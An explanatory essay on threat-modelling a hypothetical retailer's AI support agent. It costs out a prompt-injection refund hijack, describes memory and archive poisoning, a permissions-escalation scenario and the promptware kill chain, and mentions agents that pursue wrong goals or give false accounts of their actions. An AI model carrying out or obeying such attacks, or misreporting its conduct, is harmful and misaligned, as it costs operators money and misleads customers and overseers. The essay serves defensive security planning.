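Suppose the imaginary retailer has replaced its help chatbot with a support agent that handles 10,000 tickets a day. The agent reads customer records, sends email in the retailer's name and can refund up to $200 per ticket. The retailer's programmers use a coding assistant, and the company pays for AI models through a cloud account.

Its security team works through Shostack's four questions twice. The first time, it treats customer data as the main asset. The second time, it adds the system's ability to act, spend money and be believed.

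### Customer data as the main asset

The team draws a diagram of the customer database and the several programs that read it, including the agent. Its list of threats contains only ways for records to leak. An outsider could copy the database, or a tampered package could use the coding assistant to find the database password. A malicious ticket could get the agent to email one customer's records to somebody else. An employee could look up a neighbour's orders. The team puts the cloud account last because the only customer data in it is recent chats.

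The team keeps the controls it chose for the old chatbot and adds a rule that the agent may open only the record of the customer who wrote the ticket. The team still judges its work by how many records leak. It pays little attention to the refund tool, because the tool exposes no records and the finance department has already approved the $200 limit.

This work is worth doing because a retailer that worried about refunds but neglected its records would be worse off than before. Kovalsky, in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, recalls that in August 2025 attackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI sales chat agent that connects to companies' customer databases, and used them to take data from more than 700 organisations.

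### What the system can do

The second pass starts with a list of actions. The support agent can read a record, send an email, pay a refund and give advice. The coding assistant can change the website and the agent's own instructions. Anyone with the right credentials can use the cloud account to run models or rent servers.

In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States jointly recommended classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility (Australian Signals Directorate, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026). Reversibility changes the retailer's list most. The retailer can restore its website from an earlier version and may recover some refunds, but it cannot unsend an email.

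The team then ranks the threats again. Both rankings are judgements about the system before the team adds any controls, and another company could reasonably order the threats differently.

| Threat | Rank with data as the main asset | Rank with action, spending and trust added |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider copies the customer database | 1 | 1 |
| Tampered package takes over the coding assistant | 2 | 2 |
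| Agent emails a customer's records to a stranger | 3 | 6 |
| Employee looks up records without a work reason | 4 | 7 |
| Thief uses the AI cloud account | 5 | 3 |
| Agent sends customers fraudulent emails or advice | Absent | 4 |
| Agent pays refunds for an attacker | Absent | 5 |
| Someone alters the model itself | Absent | 8 |

The top two threats stay where they were, but an attacker who controls the coding assistant could now do more damage. They could still find the database password, and could also rewrite the support agent's instructions or take the keys to the cloud account. The two smaller privacy threats move down only because others have overtaken them, so the team keeps the controls it chose for them.

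The cloud account ranks above refunds because the losses would mount faster. At the rate in the Jet Night case, a thief using the account would cost the retailer more in an hour than the refund hijack worked out below would in six days. Fraudulent emails also rank above refunds because customers who believe them lose their own money. Altered weights rank last because the attack is difficult, attackers have easier options, and the retailer can do little about it except question its provider.

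### The refund hijack in numbers

Suppose an attacker finds wording that makes the agent pay the maximum refund, and the wording works on 1% of a day's tickets:

10,000 tickets × 1% × $200 = $20,000 a day.

No record leaves the company, and each refund is within the agent's limit. If nobody notices for a week, the retailer loses $140,000. Capping the agent's total refunds at $5,000 a day would cut that loss to at most $35,000.

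How much the limit affects honest customers depends on how much they normally claim. Suppose the agent makes 75 genuine refunds a day, averaging $40, for a total of $3,000. On an ordinary day the limit affects nobody. It also works as an alarm, because genuine claims alone should rarely reach it.

On the day of the attack, the agent receives $23,000 of claims and can pay $5,000. If genuine and malicious claims arrive evenly mixed, the attacker gets about $4,350 and honest customers get about $650. The other 59 honest customers have to wait for staff, in a queue that also contains 78 malicious claims. Clearing the queue takes more than 11 hours at five minutes per claim. The limit applies only to the agent, so the total loss could exceed $5,000. If staff wrongly approve one in ten of the malicious claims, they pay out roughly another $1,600.

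An attacker who acts early in the day delays more honest customers. The first 25 malicious refunds would use up the whole allowance, and all 75 honest customers would have to wait. A busy season could also cause delays without any attack. If genuine claims quadrupled to $12,000 a day in January, 175 customers would wait each day, so the retailer would need a higher limit for that month.

The retailer could instead lower the limit per ticket to $50, which would reduce the same 100 malicious refunds to $5,000. But if 19 of the 75 genuine claims each day are for more than $50, those 19 customers would have to wait. The daily limit delays fewer honest customers unless attacks happen on more than about one day in three. It also caps the total loss if the attacker sends more tickets, which a limit per ticket does not.

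Making the refund tool pay only the card that bought the goods may help more than either limit, because an outsider would then have to make a real purchase before profiting from a refund. Someone who only wants to hurt the retailer could still trigger refunds to honest customers, perhaps by planting text in a product review that the agent reads while handling their tickets.

The team should also consider removing the risk by having the agent prepare each refund for a person to approve. The five countries' agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and reading customer records and paying out money are hard to describe that way. Reviewing 75 refunds at five minutes each would take just over six hours, so the retailer could avoid automatic refunds for roughly the cost of one employee. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much customers value an immediate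 answer.

### The agent as a possible insider

Retailers already set refund limits for new clerks, require a supervisor to approve large payments, and investigate unusual patterns. The agent needs the same controls. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an attacker can use a compromised agent as an insider threat, because it has legitimate access and may appear to work normally.

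The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, makes a related argument about agents that pursue the wrong goals without any attacker. Such an agent could gather data, credentials and influence through steps that each comply with the rules, and it has no colleagues who might notice odd behaviour. The same controls would limit an agent that an outsider is steering, so it matters little to the retailer whether anything like this has happened in a company's support department.

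An agent differs from a dishonest clerk in two ways that affect the controls. It can pay 100 refunds within minutes, so a monthly audit is too slow. Every copy of the agent also has the same weakness, so an attacker's wording that works on one ticket may work on hundreds. The retailer should therefore count refunds across all tickets and copies, not separately for each.

One of the agencies' scenarios closely resembles the retailer's system. A company's agent sorts support tickets and looks up accounts. The company adds an outside scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and the system checks permissions only at startup. An attacker compromises the component, uses the old permissions to call account-management functions, and then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Either checking permissions for every request or separating the agents from one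 another would have interrupted this attack. The scenario is invented, so it shows how the weaknesses combine but not how often they do.

### Misuse made of permitted actions

"The agent must not do anything harmful" is too vague for software to enforce, so the team has to define misuse for each permitted action. For refunds, the team might require that the customer who wrote the ticket placed the order, that the refund does not exceed the price, and that the order has not already been refunded. These rules will block some honest people, such as someone returning a gift that a relative bought, so blocked tickets go to staff.

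Rules about single actions can miss harmful combinations. Abaev and colleagues give the example of an agent that exports sensitive data to a temporary file and then emails the file, with permission for both steps. The retailer's agent could similarly change the email address on an account and then send a password reset to the new address. The team could forbid the agent from doing both on one ticket.

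Ordinary permission software may struggle to enforce such a rule. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) explains that most of it approves or denies each request without considering what the agent did earlier in the session. Tallam proposes a system that tracks the session and who delegated the task. It can also pause an action, reduce the agent's authority or undo a completed step. In tests, its central component took millionths of a second per decision, so speed should not be an obstacle, but Tallam has not yet tested the full design on a live agent.

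Most permission systems are already designed to prevent more than data theft. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 systems that let individual users decide what an agent may do. Twelve are designed to protect the agent's whole task, including its actions and the data it handles. Three are designed to prevent only data theft, and six have no stated threat model. Most of the stated threat models treat the agent itself as the potential adversary, because it may make mistakes or follow an injected instruction.

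The retailer's first pass was therefore narrower than most of this research. The review is weaker evidence about what companies do, because it covers 21 proposals, 12 of them preprints, that the researchers found by following citations. Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The agents tended either to ask the user for approval very often or to rely on an AI reviewer that gave the user little insight or control.

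None of the 21 systems fully combined low user effort, formally defined rules and predictable enforcement. The retailer can accept more effort than a private user would, because one team writes the rules for all 10,000 tickets. But even a system that protects the whole task might approve each $200 refund, because each is a reasonable response to its own ticket, so the retailer still needs the daily limit.

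### Victims outside the company

The first pass included customers only as people whose records might leak. On the second pass, the team adds a column for who gets hurt. A customer who receives a fraudulent email from the retailer's real address may hand over card details. If an intruder uses the cloud account to attack other companies, the retailer might face only a modest bill while those companies lose data.

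The Infosecurity Magazine commentary on the Hugging Face incident suggests asking, for this column, what an attacker could achieve by going through the company. For the retailer, this means considering suppliers and delivery firms, whose staff are used to acting on its emails. An attacker could get the agent to tell a delivery firm that a parcel has a new address. Infosecurity Magazine also raises the possibility that a company could be legally responsible for what its agents do to others.

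The new column changes the controls as well as the list. The team restricts the agent to emailing the customer on the ticket and sends any other message to staff. It also prepares a way to warn customers without the agent's email account, because people who have just received a fraudulent message from that address have good reason to ignore a second one.

### Planning the recovery

Traditional recovery plans focus on restoring files and notifying people whose data leaked. At a US government workshop in May, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services argued that each phase of the usual response needs rethinking when the target is a model or an agent (summarized in NIST, 2026). The retailer's recovery has to undo actions as well as restore data, and the order of the steps matters.

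**The team first disconnects the agent from email and refunds**, then copies its instructions, memory and logs. The payment company has the most reliable record of the refunds, because a hijacked agent may give a false account of what it did. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, recommends treating the agent's account as a claim, not as evidence. The article also gives a reason to keep logs for a long time. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to police in Philadelphia in July went undetected for 72 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach involving Gemini. Logs kept for only 30 days would have been useless in both cases.

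The team needs a list of every key the agent could use, because it has to cancel each one with the company that issued it. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* relays the example of OpenCode, a coding agent whose hosted service exposed some users' keys for other companies' models in October 2026. Users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the account owner could have the key cancelled, and that person might not have known about the leak.

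The team restores the agent's system prompt, settings and rules from copies that it approved earlier and stored where the agent cannot change them, and does the same for the coding assistant's settings files. The retailer has no weights to restore, but it can return to a specific earlier version of the provider's model if the provider still offers it. A company that runs its own model would reload weights whose fingerprint it has checked.

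**Clearing the memory and the sources.** Deleting the agent's notes may not be enough. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes instructions in the agent's long-term memory, which influence every later session, from instructions in documents or emails, which take effect only when the agent retrieves them. If the support agent searches old tickets for solutions, a malicious ticket in the archive could hijack it again a month after the team cleared its memory. The team has to find the original malicious text and remove it from everything the agent reads. Clearing all the memory is the safest choice, but it also deletes useful notes about customers' open complaints, so the retailer may prefer to restore a copy of the memory from before the first malicious ticket.

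**The team tries to reverse the attacker's actions.** It stops any refunds the bank has not yet completed and tries to recover the others. It writes to everyone who received a fraudulent email and customers who received advice while the altered instructions were in use. It also checks for changes to accounts, such as new email addresses, because an attacker could use these to return after the retailer has replaced every key.

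After confirming that the attacker no longer has any access, the team restarts the agent with less authority. It runs for a few days with a small refund limit and no email before the retailer restores its full permissions. If the team had restarted it before removing the malicious ticket, the first customer with a similar problem could have set off the hijack again.

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents like this. The practices are for developers who train or test very capable agents, not for organisations like the one in this example. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they cover preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting, and include confirming containment before agents resume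 work.

The practices concern agents that undermine their operators' controls without anyone telling them to. TechRadar and Lebanon24 report that the practices exclude harm from injected instructions or a backdoored model, so the refund hijack would fall outside their definition. Critics of the practices work for security companies that sell related products, but they make a good practical point. When the refunds start, the retailer can't tell whether an attacker is responsible or the agent has gone wrong by itself, so it needs one plan that works in both cases, as most of the steps above do.

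To answer the fourth question, whether it did a good job, the team now needs a measure other than the number of leaked records. It can send the agent a harmless test ticket designed to obtain a one-dollar refund, then record whether the agent paid, how long staff took to notice, and how long they took to cancel the keys and reverse the payment.

### What the published frameworks capture

The team could have started from a published list of threats, such as MITRE's ATLAS. OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, released a list of the top ten risks for agents in December 2025 after consulting more than 100 experts. Brodt and colleagues' promptware kill chain divides an attack that begins with a prompt into seven stages: initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement, and actions on objective.

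| Threat to the retailer | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP's list for agents | Promptware kill chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked refunds | Prompt injection and use of the agent's tools | Goal hijack, tool misuse | First and last stages |
| Malicious text in memory or old tickets | Poisoning of the agent's context | Memory and context poisoning | Persistence |
| Tampered package in the coding assistant | Supply-chain compromise | Supply-chain vulnerabilities | Only if a prompt starts the attack |
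| Thief runs up the cloud bill | Valid accounts, cost harvesting | Partly, under identity and privilege abuse | Not covered |
| Customers believe fraudulent advice | Harm to users | Exploitation of human trust | Only if a prompt starts the attack |
| Agent exceeds its task without an attacker | Not covered | Rogue agents | Not covered |

OWASP's list fits this example best. Giskard (2025), an AI testing company, names the list's ten categories, which include tool misuse, unexpected code execution, insecure communication between agents and cascading failures. Tool misuse describes the refund hijack well because it covers legitimate tools that an agent misuses after poisoned input or because of excessive privileges, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. The list is weaker on the cloud account, where a thief can run up a bill without any agent. OWASP's separate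 list for language model applications covers excessive use, so the retailer needs both lists.

ATLAS helps the team describe how an attack works in terms that defenders at other companies will recognise. It is less useful when an agent causes harm without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend both ATLAS and OWASP's work, but caution that ATLAS and OWASP's older list focus on language model weaknesses and may miss some attacks specific to agents.

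The kill chain shows the team where it could interrupt a long attack. If malicious text gets past the filter, for example, the team may still be able to stop it from entering memory or spreading to other agents. Brodt and colleagues applied the chain to 36 incidents and studies from 2023 to January 2026, and found that at least 21 went through four or more stages. Many of these were researchers' demonstrations, so the trend towards longer attacks partly reflects what researchers chose to demonstrate.

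The refund hijack would look minor on this scale because it has so few stages. The attacker can skip the second stage, getting the model to do something it would normally refuse, because the agent already pays refunds routinely. The attack also needs no memory, remote control or spread to other systems. Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, lost $47,000 in November 2024 through an attack with only three stages. The loss shows that a short attack can be expensive, though not that criminals commonly do this, because Freysa was a public game in which players tried to talk the agent into paying. Brodt and colleagues recognise that the damage depends on what the application can do, and the number of stages doesn't measure that.

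All three frameworks are general lists, so they cannot include the facts that determined the retailer's ranking, such as the $200 limit, the lack of a daily limit, and how many honest customers claim refunds. A team that ticks off every category could still miss that its agent can pay out $20,000 in a day.

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to make entries more specific by connecting the boundary where an attack enters, the part of the system it affects and the security property it violates. A list organised by only one of these can hide the path between them. For the retailer, a malicious instruction enters through the ticket, affects the refund tool and causes an unauthorised payment, which suggests three places for a control. Baek and colleagues also compared the known threats with 22 studies that tested attacks and published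 code, data or similar material. Those studies mostly covered prompts, memory and tools in single agents, with less on the relationship between people and agents. The retailer therefore has less published evidence on the threat of customers believing fraudulent advice, though Baek and colleagues warn that their selection does not represent all the research.

### Do older methods already cover this?

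A sceptic could reasonably object that the second pass found nothing new. An unauthorised refund violates integrity, because the payment system did something that no entitled person intended. An exhausted cloud allowance is a loss of availability. The compiler at Tymshare misused a legitimate permission decades before support agents existed. Accountants have long required different people to request and approve a payment.

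Much official advice supports the objection. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to manage AI security within their existing frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. According to Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025), NIST planned to adapt its standard catalogue of security controls to agents, focusing on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that when the US government asked for comments on agent security in early 2026, the most common position was that NIST should extend what it already had. Even Tallam, who argues that current permission software is inadequate, bases the replacement on long-established principles such as giving each program only the privileges it needs.

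The objection is right about the principles. Nearly every threat in the retailer's table fits one of the three traditional properties if the team interprets integrity broadly enough to include the purpose of an action. The main exception is still the thief who uses spare capacity in the cloud account and harms the retailer only by running up its bill.

In practice, though, teams often interpret integrity as the accuracy of records. By that test, the refund hijack is not a failure, because the payment log is correct and no refund exceeded the limit. NIST's planned focus on data could encourage the same narrow reading. A team would find the hijack only if it asked who can cause a payment, how many payments they can cause in a day, and whether anyone would notice.

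Existing procedures also need new steps, not just new examples. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among commenters that established principles still apply to agents but need adapting. A responder who looks for an intruder to expel may find only the retailer's own agent, working under its own account. The plan has to tell that responder to remove a ticket from an archive and ask a bank to return money, which few older plans would do.

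The retailer therefore needs to ask the old questions about actions as well as records, and to include its finance and customer service staff when it does. It doesn't need a fourth property or a separate AI security department. A company that already asks how much one clerk could pay out in a day, and who would stop it, could have found the refund hijack by asking the same questions about the agent.
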